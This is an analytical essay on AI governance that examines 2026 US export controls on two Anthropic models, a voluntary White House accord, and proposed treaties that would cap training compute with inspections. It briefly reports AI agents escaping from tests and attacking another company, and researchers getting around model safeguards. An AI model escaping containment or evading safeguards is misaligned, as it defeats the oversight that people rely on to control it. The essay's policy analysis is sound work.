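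Companies have sometimes left a country altogether because of its rules, as Google and Meta left China over its censorship laws. But threats to leave are not always serious. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a 2023 warning by OpenAI's chief executive that the company might quit the EU if its rules went too far. OpenAI stayed, and has since signed the EU's Code of Practice. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes how, under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, some companies waited months for approval and others switched from generative AI to industrial uses of AI.

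There is less evidence that developers move to escape safety rules. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that they might, but gives no example of one that has. Moving a laboratory means moving researchers and finding new data centres, whereas delaying a launch in one region requires neither. So far, a strict government seems more likely to lose access to products than to drive developers abroad, though a rule that cost developers much more could change this.

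Lancieri and colleagues saw four possible results when many countries regulate AI at once: different national rules coexist, governments harmonise them, one powerful market's rules spread, or companies have to build separate products for each bloc. They expected fragmentation, with selective cooperation between allies, and thought a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term.

### The American measures of June 2026

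In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. The White House drafted an executive order that would have let the government test powerful models 90 days before release, but Trump cancelled the signing hours before the ceremony. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Sheehan, the version Trump signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

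Both main parts of the order were voluntary. Just Security describes them as a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can work together on software vulnerabilities, and a framework for reviewing frontier models. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that security agencies had to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and that developers could then ask whether an unreleased model fell within the framework. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, which Just Security argued the president could not lawfully have imposed without statutory authority.

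Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that export law now required it to have a licence to provide two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts the 24 hours before the letter. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

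Kahn (2026) reported that the requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Strict rules sometimes spread for much the same reason, because companies cannot easily run two versions of a service.

Customers in allied countries lost the models that same night. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable until public access returned on 30 June, 18 days after the letter. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented",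 according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown identifies two grounds in the letter. The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but says that no one had previously used these grounds to restrict every foreign person worldwide.

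The letter also treated access to a model as an export, contrary to the department's earlier position on cloud software. When a foreigner sends a question to a model on an American server, the software stays there. According to Harvard Law Review, the department probably could not have put the models on its list of controlled items instead, because the Trump administration had already rescinded the rule that would have created the relevant category. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's statutory authority.

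The letter seems to have influenced other developers. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received approval for a broad launch in July. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) concludes that companies now have to treat the government's requests as conditions of release. This is persuasive about companies' incentives, since OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its two newest products overnight.

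The episode showed governments abroad the risk of depending on models that another country can switch off. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that such restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. The 18-day interruption may not have been enough to make many customers switch suppliers, but it gave them a reason to keep a second one.

### The White House accord

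After AI agents escaped from tests over the summer, the administration chose a voluntary pledge. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chip designer AMD attended but did not sign.

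The accord describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess both, and an independent committee of the board should review the findings and make sure managers fix any problems. Trump called the document "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

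In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States, criticizes the AI safety accord. CFIUS can make companies accept conditions to protect national security, and by law those conditions must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The former official thinks the accord leaves others to arrange all of this. It compels nobody to act and does not change the commercial incentive to keep testing frontier capabilities. Its wording is also too weak to enforce, because the companies only "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the controls. They say "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and set standards.

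Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, compares the accord with the voluntary pledges that President Biden obtained in 2023. The accord goes further in one respect, because the companies agreed to place outside experts in their development process who can raise the alarm. But Sanger points out that drug companies are not allowed to approve their own medicines, and that AI developers need more government approvals for a data centre than for the models it will help create.

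The accord might still matter if Congress turned its four layers into law, but existing law may do more in the meantime. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can pursue unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its investigation of leading AI companies. A company that breaks a clear public promise may be deceiving its customers, but it would be hard to build a deception case on what a company merely believes it should do.

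### The case for relying on national rules

National governments can act quickly. The Commerce Department's letter took effect within hours, whereas the Council of Europe's convention had one ratification two years after it opened for signature. Speed also helps governments correct their mistakes. Sheehan describes how China issued narrow rules from 2021 onwards, each building on the last, and left many details to technical standards. Its regulators understood the technology only crudely at first, but they became better at enforcement after years of meeting with companies and reviewing their test results.

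National rules are also easier for the public to control. Voters can remove a government, a parliament can repeal a bad law, and a company can challenge an order in court. The June letter is an awkward example, since the administration acted fast partly by avoiding Congress, but its critics propose national remedies. Rasser wants a statutory agency to review the security of frontier models, with emergency powers and safeguards against capture by industry. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to be public and open to challenge in court. Both accept that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model.

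Another argument is that countries can best protect themselves by preparing for harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on technical progress. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so making models behave as intended is only part of the defence they propose. The most neglected part, they say, is resilience, which RAND (2026) defines as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. A government can repair vulnerable software or improve its disease surveillance without a rival's agreement.

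AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* compares this with trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. The essay argues that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that rival states can match frontier capabilities within months. It accepts that testing before release can give defenders useful time to prepare, but is more skeptical of measures that act on anticipated harm, restrict people who did not cause it, and bypass normal lawmaking. The June letter had all three features to some degree, though the reported flaw in the safeguards made the danger less speculative.

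Resilience has limits too. Slow adoption by businesses won't delay an attacker, as the same essay acknowledges, so the argument depends on defenders benefiting from AI at least as much as attackers do. The essay also says governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. A well-prepared country can still suffer from an epidemic that begins in a country with poor disease surveillance. If AI could cause a catastrophe too large to recover from, preparation at home would not be enough.

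### Open models and exempt activities

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. If a Chinese company publishes one, the European Commission can penalise businesses that sell services based on it in Europe, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded. American duties on domestic companies don't apply to the developer, and export controls on American models don't cover the model. AI as Normal Technology estimates that publicly available capabilities are at most a few months behind the frontier. National rules for developers can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but dealing with its eventual spread requires either preparation or an agreement with the other countries that have such developers.

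Exemptions also leave gaps. For example, the AI Act's disputed exemption for research may cover the tests from which AI agents escaped. A foreign laboratory that offered nothing in Europe would probably not have to explain itself to the AI Office, even if its agents attacked a European company. Prosecutors could use ordinary laws against hacking, but only after the damage was done, and much of the evidence might be abroad.

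The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. People in other countries have to trust a government to restrain its own use of these systems. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that it will. Rasser recounts that in March 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic sought limits on how the government would use its models.

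### Does rivalry weaken domestic rules?

Governments could close some of these gaps with stricter laws, but many fear this would help their rivals. Trump gave this reason for cancelling the first version of the June order. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it did not become law. Its supporters argued that America would lose the AI race to China without it.

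Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it assumes that a lead gained through speed will last, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that the extra speed makes a country safer overall. The first assumption looks doubtful because, according to figures Abiri cites, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But the narrowing gap is also a problem for national regulation. If rivals catch up within months, a country that makes its own models safer may soon face equally capable foreign models without the same safeguards.

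China's experience counts against the second assumption. Its rules require developers to test generative models with thousands of sensitive questions before release, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable to the authorities. Sheehan notes that these rules delayed some products at first, yet Chinese companies largely caught up with American ones while the rules were in force. Sheehan gives more weight to capital, researchers and computing power, and does not claim that regulation caused the catch-up. This doesn't show how fast China would have moved without the rules, but it makes it hard to argue that regulation on that scale is ruinous.

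Competition between countries seems to make governments reluctant to slow their own developers and more willing to restrict foreigners. The administration that shortened a voluntary testing period for fear of falling behind China also imposed a worldwide licence requirement, partly to keep two models from foreign military intelligence. Rules that barely delay developers may therefore survive this competition best. Sheehan says that many of the proposals now under serious consideration in the United States would simply provide ways to check what companies claim about their models.

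## Choosing the form of international agreement

A government that needs other countries' help with a risk has to decide how much to ask of them. The lightest option is a political commitment. Governments can also sign a framework convention and add detail in later protocols, set up a body to write technical standards, or agree on a treaty with limits that inspectors can verify. The more an agreement would restrain a country, the harder it usually is to persuade that country to sign.

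### What each form asks of a state

Political commitments are quick because no parliament has to ratify them, and governments can often finish one in time for a summit. They suit cooperation that everyone already wants, but a government that changes its mind can stop complying, and the others have no legal claim against it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent proposals, including one that Klein and Patrick wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024. Klein and Patrick expected short-term progress on AI to consist of declarations, nonbinding agreements and shared norms, which might prepare the ground for firmer rules.

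A framework convention binds its members mostly to general aims and procedures. The specific duties come in protocols, which states negotiate and ratify separately. Under the UN climate convention, for example, governments agreed to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations and set up a conference that could adopt protocols on how to do it. Villalobos and Maas recommend this approach for AI because it allows precise duties where governments know what they want and looser ones elsewhere. They accept that such a convention might be too broad to matter. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Villalobos and Maas propose listing the intended protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them, to address this.

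Even a successful convention can be slow. Members of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention adopted a protocol on illicit trade in 2012, but it took effect only in 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. That six-year wait is longer than the four years ChatGPT has existed. According to the same article, a convention can also protect national law. Uruguay relied heavily on the tobacco convention when it defended one of its measures before a tribunal. A country whose AI law was challenged might use a treaty in the same way.

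Two international organisations, ISO and the IEC, already have a joint subcommittee that sets standards for AI. Its standards are not binding unless a law or contract refers to them. Voluntary standards are enough when countries mainly want their rules to be compatible. They do little about a country that expects to gain by ignoring them, so Trager and colleagues would add trade restrictions against states that fail to meet the standards.

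A treaty with verified limits can restrain a country that joins it. How long a treaty takes to negotiate depends mostly on whether governments want it. Negotiators finished the Montreal Protocol on ozone in nine months, while the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991.

| Form | What a state must do | Speed | Risks it fits | How it fails |
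|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | Nothing by law | Often months | Those where nobody gains by breaking the promise | Governments lose interest or change |
| Framework convention with protocols | Meet general duties, and obey any protocol it ratifies | Years, then often years more for each protocol | Serious risks that governments can't yet define precisely | Protocols come late, or important states stay out |
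| Standard-setting body | Nothing until its own law refers to the standard | Months to years for each standard | Coordination problems | States that would gain by ignoring the standard do so |
| Treaty with verified limits | Keep the limits and accept inspection | Under a year to a decade | Mutual restraint and weakest links | Secret breaches, withdrawal, or no agreement at all |

### The conditional AI safety treaty

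Proposals for the strictest form differ over how much to ban. Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would ban nothing in advance but would stop developers from training powerful models if a public body found the risk unacceptable. It would cover civilian and military models, and they think it would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

The treaty would apply above a compute threshold. The paper proposing it leaves the figure to AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models for several governments. The institutes would also revise the threshold and decide how to count the compute. Thresholds in the other proposals the paper reviews differ by a factor of ten thousand, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and the highest matches the EU's. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would already have covered between 50 and 100 models by mid-2025, according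 to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

Above the threshold, a developer would face three audits. A safety institute or other public body would test the model at intervals during development, with access to some or all of its inner workings. Accredited private firms could do the other two, checking the developer's security and its governance, meaning its risk procedures and whether its staff take safety seriously. Compute providers would have to identify their customers and report how much processing power each used.

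The institutes could also trigger a pause. If they judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of control, the state concerned would have to ensure that development stopped. Under the proposal, the institutes should be "convinced" that a model is acceptable, but a pause is required only when they determine that it isn't. Inconclusive tests would satisfy neither condition. They could be common, because model evaluations are still immature, and the UK's institute has stated that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A final text would have to settle whether inconclusive results stop a training run, and developers would presumably fight hard over that clause.

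States would implement most of the agreement through national law. Each would need to give its institute access to models, impose the duties on compute providers, and create a power to halt a company's training run. The institutes would also have to accept each other's verdicts, because an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country. The United States and China would then each rely on the other's institute to judge the other's models. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but the national institutes and their states would still decide whether to pause.

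### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, think a case-by-case system would be too risky. Their draft would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers could show how to build it safely. It defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can test for that before training a model, the working limits use compute:

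- Below 10²² FLOP, developers could train without approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to disclose their code and data and use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

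A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. The weights of many of these models are already public, so governments can't stop people from using them, but they could stop anyone from making large improvements to them.

These limits are far below those in current law. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text would avoid the extra duties in both the EU and California, but it would use nine times the training compute that the ban allows.

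The limits would have little effect if developers could train on hidden chips. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, and large data centres could stay where they were. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

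The choice of 16 chips follows from the training limits. Under the draft's assumptions, each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 16 perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶.

Time to reach 10²² FLOP: about 7 days

Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP: about 2 years

Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could reach the monitored range in a week but would need two years to reach the banned range.

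That calculation assumes that training methods do not improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years, and a training run too small to need approval could then produce a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. This restriction may be the hardest part to enforce, since people can develop ideas without a data centre.

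Inspectors would watch declared facilities continuously. A country that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country. The agreement's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. Each of the two could therefore apparently veto an inspection of its own territory, which is a serious weakness in a treaty meant to reassure them about each other. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the data the agreement's technical body collects and forbidding members to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote surveillance.

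A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it would still be subject to what the draft calls protective actions, which range from sabotage by hackers to, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Members could also take these actions against countries that never joined. The draft bases them on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, although lawyers have long disagreed about whether that right permits force before an attack.

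National governments would still have to ban the prohibited training in their own law, use sales records and police powers to find chips, protect whistleblowers, and set up an agency to penalise forbidden research. The US government might have to compensate owners whose chips it took.

One assumption in the draft may be out of date. Scher and colleagues focused on training because, as of August 2025, running existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. Models have become much more capable since. If models already in use can do a large share of AI research, limiting new training would no longer be enough, and inspectors would also have to check what people use existing models for. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be more invasive and might be impossible.

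### Is a binding limit worth its costs?

The argument for such a limit begins with the claim that a country gains little by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the rule elsewhere, someone else would catch up, probably within a couple of years. A declaration wouldn't change this, because each developer would still fear that the others were continuing. On this view, governments will give up the race only under an agreement with both verification and penalties.

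The reasoning is sound if superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. Scher and colleagues argue from a 10% chance of extinction, a risk they say no other industry would tolerate. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that countries could adapt as capabilities spread, has much less reason to accept the drawbacks. Scher and colleagues reply to the argument about adaptation that some attacks, such as those with biological weapons, may always be cheaper to carry out than to defend against.

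Sovereignty is the most immediate objection. Every country would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres and give them a veto over larger training runs. Countries other than the two leading powers would give up even more, because amendments would take effect as soon as the Executive Council agreed on them, so two governments could change the obligations of all the others. The draft lets the Council admit new members, but its current terms would hardly appeal to India or France. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join anyway once they understand the danger, with access to chips as an incentive and sanctions if necessary.

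Defining what to limit is also difficult. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, and experts disagree about whether to count compute used after a model's initial training. The definition of forbidden research is vaguer still, since it covers work that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence. A technical body would decide case by case, and cautious universities might abandon useful work to avoid breaking the ban. Scher and colleagues say that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude things like spellcheckers.

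A government could also abuse the powers the agreement gives it. It would have to know where the chips are, monitor large training runs and keep track of researchers' jobs, all of which would appeal to an authoritarian state. The draft's answer is that the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence, perhaps ten people or fewer, could hold unprecedented power. That is a reason to prevent superintelligence, but it doesn't make the surveillance safe. The provisions on force are open to abuse too. The Executive Council would review each strike, but since it acts by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

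Finally, a halt would forgo the benefits of the models it prevents. People could keep using existing models, and specialised work on medicine or materials could continue, but Scher and colleagues still list forgone benefits, losses to industry and financial markets, and the end of America's technological lead among its drawbacks. The conditional treaty would give up much less, since it stops only models that fail an audit, but it relies on auditors recognising a dangerous model in time.

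### Do treaties work?

All of this assumes that states keep the treaties they sign. The largest study of the question, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), is discouraging. It combined the quantitative research on treaties between more than two countries. The researchers searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, about 82 of which gave enough detail to pool their results statistically in a meta-analysis. Co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that they analysed 53 treaties in all.

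Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their members intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no significant benefit on average. Some may have done harm. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, tended to have more child labour afterwards. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

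The study also compared ways of getting states to comply. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms seemed to help. These allow a court, committee or similar authority to impose a specific penalty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This counts against the Council of Europe's AI convention, which relies on oversight and reporting. The conditional AI safety treaty has a similar problem. Scholefield and colleagues think trade and shared benefits are promising incentives, but the provisions they list include no penalty for a state that refuses to order a pause.

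The finding about enforcement is based on little evidence, however. Yun reports in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* that two of the five environmental treaties had enforcement mechanisms, but none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. Outside trade and finance, the result therefore appears to rest on two environmental treaties, which may have succeeded for other reasons. Nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, but Poirier told Nautilus that treaties in this group worked with or without them. Their members may have complied because they benefited from doing so.

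There are other reasons for caution. Countries choose which treaties to join, so members may differ from non-members in ways unrelated to the treaty. To compare outcomes as different as trade and child labour, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures an effect relative to its uncertainty, so a high value can come from a large sample as well as from a large effect.

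A treaty's measured effect also depends on how well researchers estimate what would have happened without it. Early evaluations of the 1985 Helsinki Protocol on sulphur dioxide found no effect. A later study, which constructed this estimate more carefully, estimated that members' emissions after ten years were 22% lower than they would have been without the treaty. When a study finds no effect, the treaty may have failed, or the method may have been too weak to detect an effect.

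The study's most important limitation for AI may be its sample, which excluded treaties between only two countries, and therefore the American–Soviet arms agreements that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents for inspection. The sample also included no enforced security treaty, so the study provides almost no direct evidence about whether a verified and enforced limit on AI would work. It does give good reason to doubt treaties that contain only principles and reporting.

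### Why the Montreal Protocol succeeded

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of an environmental treaty that worked. Production and consumption of CFCs, the main chemicals destroying the ozone layer, fell by more than 80% within a decade, according to Dugoua (2021). Member countries had to cut CFCs on a schedule and restrict trade in them with countries outside the treaty. They also threatened to ban products made with CFCs. A company in a country that stayed out therefore risked losing its export markets.

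The treaty also started small. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed at first, and they agreed to halve CFCs over 12 years. Every country has now joined, and members have strengthened the treaty repeatedly. They add new chemicals through amendments, which each state has to ratify, and can speed up the schedule for chemicals already on the list through a quicker process called an adjustment. Expert panels advised on the science and the available substitutes, and richer members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones comply.

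Design was only part of the explanation. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of twenty years of research, calls problems "benign" when countries want the same thing, and notes that some researchers attribute the EU's quick results on ozone to the problem being benign. Even so, scientists have recently found evidence that some countries may be producing banned chemicals again.

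Parts of this design would suit AI. A few companies make most advanced chips, much as a small number of firms made CFCs. The draft from Scher and colleagues would likewise deny chips to countries outside the agreement. An AI treaty could also let members lower a compute threshold by adjustment, without waiting for dozens of parliaments to ratify the change. But CFCs had cheap substitutes, and the most capable general-purpose models have no obvious one. Starting small is also less useful against a weakest-link risk, because compliance by half the world might not protect anyone.

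### One central body or several?

Governments also have to decide whether one organisation should run all this. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for lessons in the history of other international regimes. They found that a central body has more political influence and is more efficient, since states don't have to send delegates to a dozen forums. A well-designed one can also stop states from choosing the forum with the weakest rules. But a central body may be slow to act and hard to reform. It also faces a dilemma over membership, because strict rules keep states out and rules that everyone will accept tend to be weak. They concluded that the design of a central body matters more than the principle of centralising, and that a bad one could be worse than none because it would be difficult to replace.

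Klein and Patrick, in their Carnegie paper, think the question is mostly settled for now, because great-power competition, slow ratification and different approaches to regulation in the United States, China and the EU make a single strong body unlikely. They favour a "regime complex", a loose set of overlapping institutions in which different groups of countries join different initiatives. Scholefield and colleagues explain that this approach is modelled on climate policy, which has treaties, scientific panels, UN agencies and smaller clubs. That model is only partly encouraging, since carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about 75% between 1990 and 2024, although they might have risen further without these efforts.

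Evidence from past treaties gives some support to negotiating in small groups. Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties tended to have less effect the more countries negotiated them, possibly because each additional government wants some term softened. Treaties from economic organisations such as the OECD had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not. But economic organisations mostly negotiate economic treaties, which do well anyway, so the choice of organisation may explain little of the difference.

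The best form of agreement probably differs by task. If two networks both circulate warnings about AI incidents, some regulators will read the same warning twice, which does little harm. Two bodies with different limits on training would do much more harm, because a developer could look for a country that followed the looser limit, and some chips might go unrecorded between two registers. Limits therefore need a single authority more than warnings or standards do, but that authority needn't run everything else. Scher and colleagues, whose draft agreement is among the most centralised, expect that governments would in practice divide it into several agreements, as they did for nuclear weapons. One agreement created the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, another limited the spread of weapons, and a third, decades later, cut the American and Soviet arsenals.

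## Carrying out an agreement through national regulators

National regulators would do most of the daily work of carrying out an AI agreement, however many bodies oversee it. Suppose governments agreed that every developer of frontier models must report serious incidents, such as an AI agent escaping from a test and attacking another company. Governments would have to put that duty in an agreed text, each country would have to join and pass a statute, and its regulator would have to issue an order before the duty changed what any company did. The last stage would be an audit of governments, an international review of whether states have adopted and enforce the agreed rules. Someone can block or weaken the duty at every stage.

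### From agreed text to a regulator's order

Negotiators would first have to define a serious incident. If they worked by consensus, any government could hold out for a narrower definition, so the final text might only require each country to make developers report serious incidents "promptly" to a national authority. California's law would arguably satisfy that, even though when an AI system escapes without hurting anyone, the law covers the incident only in narrow circumstances. Two countries could comply with the agreement and still receive very different reports.

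Each country then has to join. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty before the president can ratify it, so 34 of 100 can block one. In 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for the UN convention on disability rights, five votes short. Many treaties never reach a vote, because the president doesn't submit them or the Senate's Foreign Relations Committee doesn't act on them.

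The alternative is an executive agreement, which binds the country internationally without a two-thirds vote. A president can make one alone if existing powers are enough to carry it out. The United States joined the Minamata Convention on mercury this way in 2013, because its laws already allowed the government to meet the convention's requirements. Existing law provides no such clear basis for an agreement on reporting AI incidents. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report large training runs, but President Trump revoked that order in 2025. A president who used the same law to require incident reports could expect a lawsuit, and a successor could drop the requirement.

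Executive agreements are also easy to leave. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, Trump left it, Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. Presidents have also withdrawn from treaties that the Senate had approved, including the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, so a Senate vote offers only limited protection.

Congress could instead approve the agreement and create the reporting duty in a single ordinary law. That takes a majority in the House and usually, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate, which is easier than getting 67. But legislators can add exceptions to such a law. Congress passed its implementing law for the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 1998, eighteen months after the treaty took effect. The law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis.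 Courts can also narrow an implementing law. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the chemical weapons law did not cover a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on a rival's door and car.

Other governments would have less to do. The EU already requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, so it might only need to adjust its definitions. China's leaders face fewer formal vetoes at home, although outsiders would find it harder to see how Chinese regulators applied the rule.

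The regulator also has a lot of influence, because it usually writes the detailed rules and exemptions. For example, the US Congress required companies to report their real owners so that criminals could not hide behind anonymous firms. Reporting began in January 2024, and FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime office, received about 15 million reports from domestic companies. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that FinCEN exempted domestic companies in March 2025, made the exemption permanent in August 2026, and now plans to delete the information it holds about Americans. The rule was meant to cover 32 million companies, but it now applies to an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year.

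FinCEN gave privacy and information security as its reasons. An AI regulator could just as easily exempt incidents during research or internal use, perhaps to protect trade secrets, without any change to the statute's text. Even a regulator that wanted the reports would need staff to identify missing ones, and a company could challenge its orders in court.

### Finance and aviation: auditing the regulator

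The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its assessors check whether a country's laws and institutions meet FATF's 40 recommendations (technical compliance) and whether the system achieves 11 outcomes in practice (effectiveness). FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* explains that effectiveness is the main part of the review and the focus of the assessors' visit to the country. The government has to prove that its measures work, so missing evidence counts against it.

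FATF may put a country with serious weaknesses on its grey list, which means the country has agreed to fix them under increased monitoring. The black list is for the worst cases. Sanction Scanner's *FATF Plenary June 2026* (2026) counted 22 countries and territories on the grey list in June. FATF removed four in October and added none, which left 18. One of the four was Côte d'Ivoire, which had spent two years on the list. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports that the country strengthened bank supervision, improved access to information on company ownership, and increased investigations and prosecutions. FATF visited to check that the reforms were working before removing it from the list.

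FATF can't fine anyone, but two economists at the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The reduction comes mostly through banks' caution and national law. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) notes that American banks' obligations come from American law, and that grey-listing does not by itself require extra checks on every customer connected to the country.

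The reviews have improved laws more than results. According to CoinGeek's summary of a FATF report, 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented the recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but the figure for effectiveness was only 21%. Results are especially weak in poor countries. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that FATF's president said in October 2026 that assessors had rated 84% of the outcomes in the least developed countries as low. Richer regions have the same problem to a lesser degree. Many countries reviewed by MONEYVAL, FATF's European partner body, improved their laws after a first review, but eucrim's *MONEYVAL* lists continuing weaknesses in prosecuting money laundering and confiscating criminals' assets.

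The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, has 193 member states. It audits how well governments oversee their airlines, airports and pilots, and publishes the results. In the early 2020s, the average country met a little under 70% of the requirements ICAO's auditors checked. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that ICAO leaves enforcement to national regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ban airlines from a country whose government falls short of the standards. China and the EU have related policies, so a country whose airlines want to fly to the largest markets has to meet at least some of the standards.

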